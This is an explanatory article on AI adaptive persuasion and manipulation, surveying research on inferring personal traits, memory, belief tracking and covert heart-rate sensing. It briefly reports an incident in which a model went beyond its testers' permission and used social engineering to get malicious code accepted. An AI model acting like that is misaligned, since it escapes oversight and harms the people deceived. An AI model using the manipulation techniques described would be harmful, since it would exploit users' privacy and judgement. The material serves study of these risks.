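# How AI systems can tailor persuasion and deception to individual people

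## What adaptive persuasion is and how it differs from a script

Adaptive persuasion changes with the person being persuaded. The persuader hears an answer, works out what is holding the person back, and chooses the next argument to suit. Good doctors, canvassers, salespeople and swindlers have always worked this way. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on text and write replies to the messages they receive, can now do the same with a great many people at once.

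In an invented example, a clinic wants Maria, who is 67, to book a flu vaccination. It sends her an automatic text saying that flu season has started, the vaccine protects her and her family, and she can reply BOOK for an appointment. She writes back that she had the vaccine last year and caught flu anyway. The program searches her reply for the word BOOK, doesn't find it, and sends the first message again.

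An LLM doing the same job acknowledges that the vaccine doesn't stop every case, but explains that it lowers the odds and tends to make the illness milder. It then asks whether anything else is putting her off, and she says the clinic is two bus rides away. Medical doubts were never the real obstacle, so the model drops the medical argument and offers her a Thursday slot at a pharmacy on her own street.

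The clinic's text message is a template, a message or script that someone writes once and sends to many people with little or no change. The LLM uses in-conversation adaptation with Maria, changing its argument, tone or request in response to what she says. Nothing it tells her is dishonest, but a single false sentence would change that, such as a claim that only two doses remained when the pharmacy had hundreds.

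### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Some researchers use "persuasion" only for open argument, while others use it for any communication that changes what someone believes or does, whether honest or not. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, describes both uses and gives a practical reason for the wider one: people or AI systems instructed to change someone's opinion are likely to mix honest reasons with manipulative ones. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, also use the wider sense. They distinguish persuasion from coercion because a person can, at least in theory, resist persuasion.

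Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning rather than giving them reasons to weigh. El-Sayed and colleagues count an AI system's output as manipulative when it is likely to shape someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by misrepresenting information or exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making in the process.

Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, which need not be about the topic of conversation. The invented vaccine shortage would deceive Maria about the world. A program that signed itself "Nurse Jane" would deceive her about the speaker. An adviser that secretly earned a fee for each booking could deceive her about its aim even if everything it wrote about flu was true. El-Sayed and colleagues classify deception as a special case of manipulation, but plenty of manipulation involves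 no falsehood. Playing on Maria's guilt about her grandchildren might be an example.

Philosophers have not agreed on what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes the main definitions and the cases that are difficult for each. Defining manipulation as hidden influence includes a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate because patients then agree more readily, but it excludes a teenager who openly nags for a phone. If manipulation is trickery, Iago is a clear example because he feeds Othello false suspicions, but peer pressure and emotional blackmail don't qualify when they trick no one. They do qualify if manipulation is pressure short of coercion, but then Iago doesn't. A definition that accepts either trickery or pressure covers most examples without explaining why the two belong together.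 *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a book chapter that reviews these definitions, suggests that none may be adequate and that there may be no definition that is.

Real conversations complicate this further because they mix the two. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and also shames the client about their body.

Most accounts of deception require an intention to deceive, and it is unclear what it would mean for an LLM to have one. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) therefore defines both deception and manipulation by AI without requiring intent. As a result, its definition of manipulation also includes jokes, plot twists and stories that play on the emotions. That breadth seems acceptable, since an observer can find out what Maria ended up believing but has no comparable way to find out what the model intended.

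The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) also count an attempt to manipulate someone as a harm in itself, even if it fails, because it is meant to bypass the person's own judgement.

### What the system knows, and when it learns it

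Profile-based tailoring fits a message to facts known before the exchange, such as age, party or personality. In politics it is usually called microtargeting. The clinic knew Maria's age before it wrote to her, so sending her a paragraph about the risks of flu after 65 would have been profile-based tailoring. No database included the two bus rides, and the model learned of them only by asking. Manipulation that uses this kind of in-conversation adaptation, with or without a prior profile, is adaptive manipulation.

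Profiles can mislead. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), which reports on a framework by the researchers Jake Teeny and Sandra Matz, gives the example of an advertiser who shows a fantasy film to a science-fiction fan because the genres seem similar, without knowing that the fan can't stand dragons and elves. In a conversation, the fan would mention this dislike.

A system with memory across conversations can start each one with what it learned in earlier ones. If it stores Maria's answers, then next October it will already have a record that she doubts the vaccine and has a long way to travel. Teeny observes that people often write to a chatbot as they would to a confidant, so their chat histories reveal private thoughts, and that a chatbot could also prompt them to reveal more. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that long contact also allows persuasion to happen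 in steps small enough to go unnoticed.

Press reports and even research papers often use "personalised" both for tailoring a message with profile data and for hearing a person's objection and answering it. In several experiments, profile data has added little, but those results don't show whether answering objections makes a system more persuasive.

### Reach against responsiveness

For most of history a persuader could reach many people or respond to each of them, but not both. *Strategy and the New Economics of Information*, by the business consultants Evans and Wurster, described this in marketing as a trade-off between richness and reach. An advertisement reaches a mass market but carries a limited message. Direct mail can be customised more but reaches fewer people, and a personal sales pitch is fully interactive but works on one customer at a time. Writing in the early years of the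 commercial internet, Evans and Wurster expected electronic networks to weaken the trade-off greatly. This soon happened for prices and product details, but answering a customer's doubts still took a person.

Broadcast propaganda was among the least adaptive forms of persuasion. *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (Pooley, 2023) follows the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, whose research bureau at Columbia University advised American agencies on wartime propaganda. From the late 1930s to the early 1950s, under several sponsors, Lazarsfeld and his colleagues repeatedly found that mass media campaigns alone rarely changed minds and that face-to-face persuasion worked much better. In 1946 the bureau studied readers of *Mr. Biggott*, a comic strip against prejudice. Many misunderstood the strip, and others, often the already bigoted, reversed its meaning to protect their own views. A canvasser might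 have noticed these reactions and tried something else. Lazarsfeld advised backing up broadcasts with local people who would talk to their neighbours, but campaigners rarely employed the staff this required because they were expensive.

In mass scams, a fraudster could send one template to millions of addresses and save human effort for the few who answered. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) identify the limited supply of human workers as the historical bottleneck for scams and personalised influence campaigns.

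Political campaigns tried to get round the trade-off with data. *Data campaigning* (Baldwin-Philippi, 2019) traces their methods back to the opinion polls of the 1940s. Computers then made it possible to pick out individuals. By 1978 Richard Viguerie, a conservative fundraiser in Virginia, kept the names and addresses of about 15 million likely donors on 3,000 rolls of magnetic tape. *Empire of Direct Mail* (Moriyama, 2022) describes how his machines sent out millions of letters with a simulated personal touch, on abortion, gun control or the Panama Canal treaties, and how hundreds of thousands of people posted back cheques for $10, $15 or $25. Some recipients wrote back to dispute the letters' claims, but an operation of that size could hardly argue with each of them.

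Campaigns then turned to commercial data, which companies had gathered for credit ratings and direct marketing. It contained far more information about voters than campaigns had ever had. Republicans were the first to exploit it fully, and Democrats worked to catch up after losing in 2004, according to Slate (2012). Barack Obama's 2008 and 2012 campaigns made data-driven campaigning famous, and it became notorious after 2016 because of Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that sorted voters by personality type.

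Baldwin-Philippi finds little evidence that the firm's personality targeting persuaded anyone. The evidence is much better for mobilising people, which means getting those who already lean towards a campaign to donate or vote. She also separates targeting, which is choosing who sees which message, from testing, which is comparing messages to see which draws more clicks or donations. She points out that the tests of 175,000 advertisement variations credited to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign were ordinary comparisons with no particular tie to personality types, although a much-repeated story said they were meant to suit each recipient's psychology. Testing does let a campaign respond slowly, by learning from the crowd and changing the next advertisement, but it doesn't give an answer to the person who objected to the last one.

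An LLM removes the staffing limit. In the experiments of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, elite human debaters took about 95 seconds to write a typical reply of 54 words, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and began replying almost immediately. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that the hard part is still getting someone's attention in the first place.

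### How an experiment measures persuasion

If Maria books her appointment after talking to the model, that doesn't show that the model persuaded her, because she might have booked anyway. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to a persuasive conversation or a control group, so that apart from the conversation, the groups differ only by chance.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used a typical design. Adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. Those in the treatment group then exchanged between two and ten rounds of messages with an LLM that had instructions to argue for a set position, and everyone rated the statements again. The persuasive effect is the average final rating in the treatment group minus the average final rating in the control group. Some invented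 figures, with 100 people in each group, show the arithmetic:

| Group | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 48 | 49 |
| Persuasive conversation | 48 | 58 |

The effect is 58 − 49 = 9 points. The treatment group rose by 10 points, but the control group rose by 1 without any persuasion, so that 1 point can't be attributed to the model.

An average shift of nine points could mean that all 100 people moved by 9, or that 15 moved by 60 and the other 85 didn't move. It doesn't mean that nine in a hundred people changed sides. Simon compares a 10-point shift to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

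Chance also affects the estimate. If individual ratings vary widely, with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% confidence interval around the 9-point estimate runs from about 1 to 17 with 100 people per group. With 4,000 per group, it narrows to between 7.7 and 10.3, which is why serious experiments recruit thousands of people. Researchers can also reduce this uncertainty by using the rating taken beforehand to adjust for where each person started.

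Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinion by 2.94 points more than a 200-word message from the same model. They also report this as a 41% larger effect, which implies that the conversation shifted opinion by roughly 10 points and the message by roughly 7. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Each of these numbers also depends on what the control group did. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had theirs chat with an AI about a neutral topic, so their figures measure the whole effect of persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues had theirs read cards with one-sided arguments, so their figures measure what a conversation adds to slanted reading, which is a harder test. On immigration, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had one group watch an unrelated video, another watch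 a video of a human advocate speaking for 30 to 60 seconds, and another talk to a chatbot. The advocate couldn't reply to viewers, so a chatbot that is more persuasive than the video may not be more persuasive than a human in conversation.

Actions, such as signing, paying or voting, take more ingenuity to measure than attitudes, which people report on a scale. Ethical constraints also limit the stakes. Akbulut and colleagues let participants give up part of a small bonus for a cause, an investment or a food supplement, all of which the researchers had invented.

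*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people signed real petitions. Participants counted as signing only if they went to a separate website and completed the process of entering their name and email address. Those who had talked to a persuasive model were more likely to sign than those who had chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. That is about 13 or 20 extra signatures for every hundred participants. The researchers had paid people to take part, though, and signing a petition takes little effort.

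Their more surprising result is that the versions of the AI that moved attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two measures was close to zero in both experiments. One experiment had 15 conditions and the other had 8, which is too few to rule out a moderate link, but the result is enough to make an attitude score a poor stand-in for behaviour. A difference in who was persuaded may partly explain this. Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. When someone who already agreed decides to sign, the petition gains a signature but the attitude score barely changes.

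## How a model reads a person and adjusts its argument

To adapt an argument to someone, a model needs evidence about that person. A company or campaign may supply a profile before the conversation starts. The person's messages usually add much more, and some systems also keep a memory of earlier conversations or receive sensor readings, such as heart rate from a watch. The model uses this evidence to estimate what the person believes and wants. It then picks a strategy, writes a reply, and revises its estimate based on the person's response.

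### The adaptation loop

A little notation helps to keep the steps apart. Write K for everything the system had before the conversation began, g for the goal, and hₜ for the conversation up to and including the person's message number t. Each turn then has four steps:

1. The model estimates the person's state of mind: mₜ = infer(K, hₜ).
2. It picks a strategy to suit the estimate and the goal: sₜ = choose(mₜ, g).
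3. It writes a reply: aₜ = write(sₜ, hₜ).
4. The person answers with a new message, uₜ₊₁. The record becomes hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + aₜ + uₜ₊₁, and the model returns to step 1.

The record includes the message and any sensor readings. In this notation, a template gives everyone the same a, profile-based tailoring makes a depend on K, and in-conversation adaptation makes a depend on hₜ.

Suppose a community choir's chatbot invites Tom to a Tuesday rehearsal, knowing only that he came to the Christmas concert. Tom replies that it sounds fun but he can't sing. The chatbot tells him, truthfully, that the choir holds no auditions and half its members can't read music. He says that's a relief, but Tuesdays are awkward. This could be a real obstacle or a polite refusal, and more reassurance about his voice wouldn't help with either, so the chatbot asks what makes Tuesdays difficult. Tom explains that his daughter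 is with him until eight. Several members bring their children, who do their homework in the next room. When the chatbot tells him this, Tom says he'll come once and see.

| Turn | Estimate of Tom's state of mind (mₜ) | Strategy (sₜ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Likes the idea, but thinks he isn't good enough | Give information about the standard |
| 2 | Less worried about his voice; something about Tuesdays is in the way | Ask a question |
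| 3 | Willing, but has to look after his daughter | Give information about children |

The loop doesn't require the goal to be good for Tom, and the goal doesn't always come from the operator. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an incident from the summer of 2026. A model trying to solve a cyber security challenge went beyond what its testers had allowed and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

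An ordinary chatbot doesn't have to carry out the four steps separately. It can reply without ever putting its estimate of the person into words. Researchers who want to study that estimate have to make it explicit. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) simulates the person being persuaded with a Bayes net, a network of beliefs linked by probabilities. In such a network, Tom's belief that he would embarrass himself supports his belief that he wouldn't enjoy the evening, so an argument that weakens one also weakens the other.

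A model's estimate of a person can make its argument more persuasive or less. *Ψ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for persuasive dialogue, includes a client who complains that protests block traffic and bother their friends. The persuader stops arguing from abstract principles and talks about what protest achieves in practice, and the client reconsiders. Another client mentions being a lab technician, and the persuader convinces them by separating metaphor from reality, a distinction likely to suit someone who thinks scientifically. But when a persuader recommends journaling and grounding techniques to a client who cares mostly about results, the advice doesn't fit.

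### What a model can infer from someone's writing

People often reveal facts about themselves without stating them. Someone who complains about waiting two more years for a free bus pass probably lives in Britain and is close to retirement. A model trained on a large amount of text has learned many such associations.

In 2023, Robin Staab, Mislav Balunović and colleagues gave GPT-4 comments from more than 500 Reddit profiles. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Can Infer Personal Details From Anonymous Text* (2023), the model inferred private information with 85% to 95% accuracy, sometimes from text that didn't mention age or location. The lower figure counts only the model's first guess, and the higher one allows three guesses.

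In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model inferred an average of nine attributes from each of 240 synthetic conversations, with three guesses per attribute. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time. The first guess is the better measure because many attributes have only a few possible values, so three guesses cover most of the possibilities. The first guess was right more often for demographic and socioeconomic attributes (80.4%) than for mental health (74.6%), even though the conversations disclosed the demographic facts less often.

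*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) draws on 1.24 million messages from logs of real chatbot conversations. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of the users' messages. The researchers removed it and had Llama 3.3 70B, a model with downloadable weights, infer each user's country of residence, gender and age bracket. They scored the model with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong attributions and missed ones. It scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Its answers for country and gender settled within the first 5% of a user's history.

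An audit of 600 of the model's explanations found that it relied heavily on stereotypes. It associated technical topics with men, technical skill with Westerners, fluent English with Americans and modern interests with young people. It misidentified half the women as men, and about a quarter of the Nigerian users and half the Pakistani users as Americans or Britons. It didn't correctly identify any user over 45, so it would probably have misidentified Maria, the 67-year-old with doubts about her flu vaccine.

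A model can therefore score well on average and still misread particular people, and a persuader that relies on its guesses will do worst with people who aren't typical. They can correct the model only if they can see the mistake. Someone in Lahore who gets a reply full of American examples may mention where they live, but someone whose age the model has misjudged may just find the argument unconvincing and leave.

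Models can also infer a person's politics from conversations about other things. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two models on posts from Debate.org and Reddit, and both could reliably identify the writer's political alignment even when the discussion wasn't explicitly political. They did better on topics that were related to politics, or whose participants also tended to join political discussions. The comparison in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* suggests that chatbots can infer political preferences better than search engines can. Search queries revealed more about religion and income, but conversations revealed more about age, education and voting preference.

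Personality is harder to infer than country or gender. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024) had people chat with a GPT-4 chatbot that then estimated their Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The estimates were most accurate when the chatbot was instructed to draw out relevant information. Even then, their average correlation with people's actual scores was 0.443, which means they accounted for about a fifth of the variation in those scores. For individual traits, the correlation ranged from 0.245 to 0.640, or from about 6% to 41% of the variation.

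Longer and more personal material seems to help. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues used models such as ChatGPT and Claude to score the traits of more than 160 people, who had recorded short daily video diaries or spoken at greater length about whatever was on their minds. The models answered personality questions as each person would. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind* reports that the results often matched people's ratings of themselves better than ratings by friends or family did. The comparison favours the models a little, because they worked from the person's own account, while friends and relatives see the person from outside and may notice things that a diary leaves out.

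A chatbot can actively draw out personal information. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) describes an experiment in which chatbots instructed to extract personal data got up to 12.5 times more of it from users. In the notation of the loop, a question is also a strategy, used to improve the next estimate.

Researchers measure age, gender and personality partly because they can check the answers. A persuader may need a different kind of information, such as the fact that Tom has his daughter with him until eight.

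### What the system keeps

Memory adds the record of one conversation to K for the next. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had stored about its users. The entries came from 65 of 80 people who had obtained their chat archives under European data protection law, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the research. ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without the user asking it to remember anything. Of all the entries, 52% contained psychological insights about the user and 28% contained personal data as defined in European law.

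Of the memory entries, 84% were directly grounded in what the user had written, while others went beyond it. In an example from InternetUA, a user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. The guess is reasonable, but the user might have been looking for a present for a nephew. The percentages describe an older version of the memory system, because OpenAI introduced a new one in January 2026, after Dash had collected the data. Users can switch the memory off.

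A model's guesses about a person can accumulate as a conversation continues. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) reports a small pilot in which 12 models updated their memory of two invented people over eight rounds of conversation. Starting from three facts, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 ended with more than 120 inferred attributes per person. The instructions encouraged this by telling every model to keep what it had already stored, but the models still differed widely. The five that accumulated attributes fastest dropped 0.4% to 5% of their entries from one round to the next, while two much smaller models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.4-nano, dropped 70% to 82%.

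AI systems can also use stored inferences for more than wording a reply. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes recent systems that draw inferences from observations of a person's activity and use them to predict what the person will do next. A wrong guess in a stored record may influence many later conversations, and the person has little chance to correct it unless they look at what the system has stored.

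### Working backwards from words to beliefs

To decide what to say to Tom, a persuader needs to know the belief behind his hesitation, not just that he is hesitant. Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, built a system that looks for this belief explicitly, using belief-desire-intention, a framework from psychology and philosophy.

In this framework, beliefs give rise to desires, desires to intentions, and intentions to actions. Tom believes that choirs are for good singers, so he is reluctant to join, so he intends to decline, so he writes that he can't sing. The persuader sees only the last of these and has to work back to the others:

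- intention: iₜ = f₁(hₜ)
- desire: dₜ = f₂(iₜ)
- belief: bₜ = f₃(iₜ, dₜ)
- strategy: sₜ = f₄(iₜ, dₜ, bₜ)

Together, i, d and b serve as the estimate m in the adaptation loop. Desire here means only the person's attitude to whatever the persuader proposes. It is −1 if the person is unwilling, 0 if hesitant and 1 if willing. A belief is a short statement for or against the proposal, such as "attending the activity is interesting".

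Ma and colleagues needed conversations labelled with these states, so they took 525 persuasive dialogues from an existing benchmark and had an LLM label every turn. Trained volunteers then checked and corrected the labels. Of 23 volunteers, 15 passed the qualifying test. The team discarded 21 dialogues, leaving 504.

Desire is labelled 1 if a person's first message contains only favourable statements about the proposal, −1 if it contains only objections, and 0 if it contains both. An objection still counts in later turns until the conversation deals with it. Tom's opening message, that the choir sounds fun but he can't sing, would get a 0. His next message settles the worry about singing but raises a problem with Tuesdays, so he stays at 0. He reaches 1 only when he agrees to come.

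The volunteers also labelled the persuader's techniques, choosing from a set of nine. Arguments, opinions, examples and information made up about 61% of the total, and reassurance, sympathy and personal stories about 34%. Questions about the other person's concerns made up less than 5%, although a question got Tom to the rehearsal.

The system works by comparing the current conversation with a library of 1,564 labelled moments from 404 of the dialogues. It goes through three stages, which give the paper its title:

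1. **Desire.** An LLM summarises the latest exchange, and the system retrieves the five library moments with the most similar summaries. It averages the labels on those five with the LLM's own probabilities. Suppose that two of the five people were unwilling and three hesitant, which gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 for unwilling, hesitant and willing. If the LLM's own figures are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, it would have answered "willing". The averages are 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25, so the system answers "hesitant".
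2. **Belief.** The system puts similar moments into the LLM's instructions as worked examples, and the LLM writes a sentence stating what the person believes.
3. **Strategy.** The system retrieves ten moments that resemble the current one in both summary and belief. It combines the techniques used in them with the LLM's own preference, giving the library 70% of the weight.

Ma and colleagues tested the method on 399 turns from the remaining 100 dialogues. The figures are percentages of correct answers. MetaMind is an earlier method that prompts a model to reason about mental states.

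| System | Desire | Belief | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 50.4 | 38.6 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with the three-stage method | 72.8 | 54.6 | 39.8 |
| GPT-5 alone | 71.6 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| GPT-5 with MetaMind | 69.3 | 31.7 | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 72.3 | 17.8 | 20.7 |

A small open model with the library beat much larger ones without it, but this doesn't make it a better judge of people in general. The method needs access to the model's internal probabilities, which the companies behind GPT-5 and Gemini don't provide, so those models were tested without the library. GPT-5 is also no longer a leading model.

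The strategy scores need careful interpretation, because an answer counts as correct if it matches the technique the persuader actually used next, whether or not that technique was a good choice. Nearly 30% of all the labelled techniques were "expression of views". If the test dialogues resemble the rest, a program that always gave that answer would score about 30%, which is better than GPT-5 did with or without MetaMind. Part of what the library supplies may be knowledge of how persuaders in this collection tend to talk.

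The scoring of beliefs is lenient in a different way. GPT-5 marked the answers and gave half a point for recognising whether a belief was favourable or unfavourable, even if the reason was wrong. A system that always got the direction right would score 50%, not far below the best result in the table, without ever identifying the reasons a persuader needs.

### The same opinion for different reasons

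Two people can hold the same belief and want the same thing but need different arguments. Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *A Thousand Faces*, give the example of two people who both find camping exhausting and want a restful weekend. One remembers a leaking tent, while the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. A better tent might persuade the first, but the second needs to hear that someone else is handling transport and meals.

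From the 1960s, psychologists argued that similar attitudes can serve different purposes for different people. Experiments in the 1990s found that messages aimed at the purpose behind an attitude can be more persuasive than those that aren't. *A Thousand Faces* uses this idea to test AI persuaders on 1,000 invented people, five for each of 200 topics. Each person has a history that explains why they hold their view, what sources they trust and what might make them reconsider. An LLM plays the person, and the persuader has to try to change their mind.

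In the main experiments, another LLM, DeepSeek, tried to persuade the person in one of three ways. It argued directly, planned its message from an estimate of the person's beliefs and desires, or kept updating its arguments as it estimated how the person's stance was changing. A conversation counted as a success only if the person explicitly accepted the proposal with no unmet conditions.

| Model playing the person and judging success | Direct argument | Planning from beliefs and desires | Updating from estimated stance |
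|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 19.5% | 21.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 25.2% | 34.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 10.0% |

Updating worked best in all three rows, which somewhat supports the idea that running the loop explicitly helps. Planning from beliefs and desires alone helped less, and hardly at all when DeepSeek played the person.

These simulated people were much harder to persuade than the characters in three earlier benchmarks. With DeepSeek in every role, the updating method succeeded at least 89% of the time on each of those three. Part of the gap arises because each benchmark defined success differently. The choice of model to simulate the person matters even more. With the same persuader, the updating method's success rate fell from 49% to 10% when Qwen replaced GPT-5 nano as both the person and the judge. None of these percentages is a reliable estimate of the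 chance of persuading a human being.

The detailed histories make the characters more coherent. Zhuang and colleagues ran conversations with 100 of the characters twice, once with the full history and once with only a basic identity and an opening view. With the full history, the characters drew on an average of 4.1 personal reasons when they weighed an argument, compared with 2.1 without it. The full history also raised the share of their statements about themselves that matched their description from 63% to 85%. A character without a history seems to make up much of its past during the conversation, so there may be no real reason behind its view for a persuader to uncover.

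### Heart rate and pupil size as evidence

Tom could have chosen not to mention his daughter, but he has much less control over his pulse. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot becomes more persuasive when it secretly receives signals from a person's body.

Researchers recruited 24 people aged 18 to 40 through a university and gave each of them a virtual-reality headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and cameras that measured their pupils. The headset gave no sign of whether the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4 Turbo, received its readings. Participants rated their agreement with 20 statements from 1 to 7, covering subjects such as education, social media and the cost of living. They each picked four on which they had a clear position and discussed each one aloud with the chatbot for six to eight minutes. The chatbot always argued the opposite side,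 in replies of no more than two sentences.

In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received sensor data after every turn showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during that turn, along with the resting average for each. It also had instructions to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and adapt its argument without mentioning the signals. In the other two conversations, it had neither the data nor these instructions.

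Participants had one conversation of each kind before they knew about the sensing. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had one more of each kind.

While the sensing was secret, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at an average of 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it, a difference of 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). When Wei and colleagues adjusted for which conversation came first, the difference fell only slightly, to 1.34.

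Besides how persuasive the chatbot seemed, the researchers measured whether it changed people's minds, by comparing their opinions before and after each conversation. Opinions moved at least one point towards the chatbot in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and in 12 of 46 without it (26%). They moved away from it in six conversations of each kind. These counts include conversations held after participants knew about the sensing, and exclude three in which the person started at the neutral midpoint. On average, sensing was associated with an extra shift of 0.57 points towards the chatbot, but the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be very small.

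The largest weakness is that the chatbot in the sensing conversations had both the readings and instructions to think about the person's state and adapt to it, and those instructions might have helped without any readings. In a pilot test, four researchers who didn't know which setup had produced which reply looked for signs that the chatbot was adapting to emotion. They saw them in 251 of 252 judgements when it had both data and instructions, in 38 when it had only the instructions and in 7 when it had only the data. The combination clearly changed how the replies read, but the pilot didn't measure persuasion or test whether the chatbot had judged anyone's emotions correctly. A chatbot that received another person's heartbeat might have changed its tone just as visibly. Repeating the experiment with swapped readings and identical instructions would show whether the signals themselves matter.

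The style of the replies may be a simpler explanation. When sensing was on, the conversations were slightly shorter, and on average 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% when it was off. A chatbot that makes statements may seem more persuasive than one that keeps asking rhetorical questions, whether or not it has data on the listener's pulse. Wei and colleagues don't settle whether this explains the result.

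The sample was also small and narrow, with 24 people from one university. Each person's four conversations covered different topics, some of which may have been easier to argue than others. GPT-4 Turbo was several generations old by 2026, and a newer model might make better use of the same signals, or might be so persuasive without them that they add little.

After participants learned of the sensing, its advantage in perceived persuasiveness fell to 0.33 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Their ratings of the chatbot also dropped sharply between the second and third conversations, with or without sensing. Because the disclosure always came at the halfway point, the study can't separate its effect from that of having already sat through two arguments in a headset. There was no matching drop in how far people's opinions moved. Even after learning of the sensing, one participant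 "couldn't really tell what it was doing" with the signals.

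## Whether persuasion depends on theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, want and believe, and to use this to predict their behaviour. The choir's chatbot seemed to have some when it asked Tom about Tuesdays instead of reassuring him again about his voice. But persuasion might not always depend on this ability. Some arguments work on almost anyone, and a model that had learned enough of them might persuade people without understanding what those people think. Ma and colleagues built their system for inferring beliefs and desires on the natural assumption that persuasion does depend on theory of mind.

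### The false-belief task

The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 to study children. In the best-known version, a girl called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and someone moves it to a box while she is away. A child who has watched this has to predict where Sally will look. The correct answer is the basket, and giving it seems to require keeping Sally's belief separate from the truth.

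The classic stories are a poor test for LLMs because their training text may include them. Michal Kosinski therefore had a research assistant, who didn't know the hypothesis, write 40 new ones by hand. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Kosinski published these results in 2024 and argued that the ability emerged from learning language. That year, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a much wider set of theory-of-mind tests. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), which describes both projects, still calls the question contested.

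One reason is that Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that models with good scores on theory-of-mind tasks could fail when the tasks were changed slightly. In a common version of the task, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, which had passed the original test, often failed to recognise that this changed the character's belief, apparently because it had learned how such stories usually go.

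GPT-3.5 is now very old, and larger models do better. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) followed two families of models through training and found that their answers to false-belief questions improved. One model, Olmo 2 13B, improved at tracking the facts of a story before it improved at tracking the characters' beliefs.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues used simple classifiers to read the internal activity of two small models. The classifiers could recover both what a character believed and what was really the case, so the models' internal activity distinguished the two. That doesn't prove that a model uses the distinction when it writes a reply. *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports that leading models match people on many theory-of-mind tests but remain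 sensitive to small changes in a test's format.

A model can reliably answer the question about Sally correctly in more than one way. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer without any reasoning about what Sally believes. They call this associative theory of mind, which links visible cues to likely behaviour. Causal theory of mind treats beliefs and desires as the causes of behaviour. Planning theory of mind uses that causal understanding to work out what to ask and say to change another person's beliefs or choices.

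A prankster who understands that Sally goes to the basket because she believes the marble is there can see that a false report about the marble would send her to the kitchen cupboard instead, provided she trusts whoever makes it. The prankster couldn't work this out from the rule about where people look.

### Inferring a state of mind and using it

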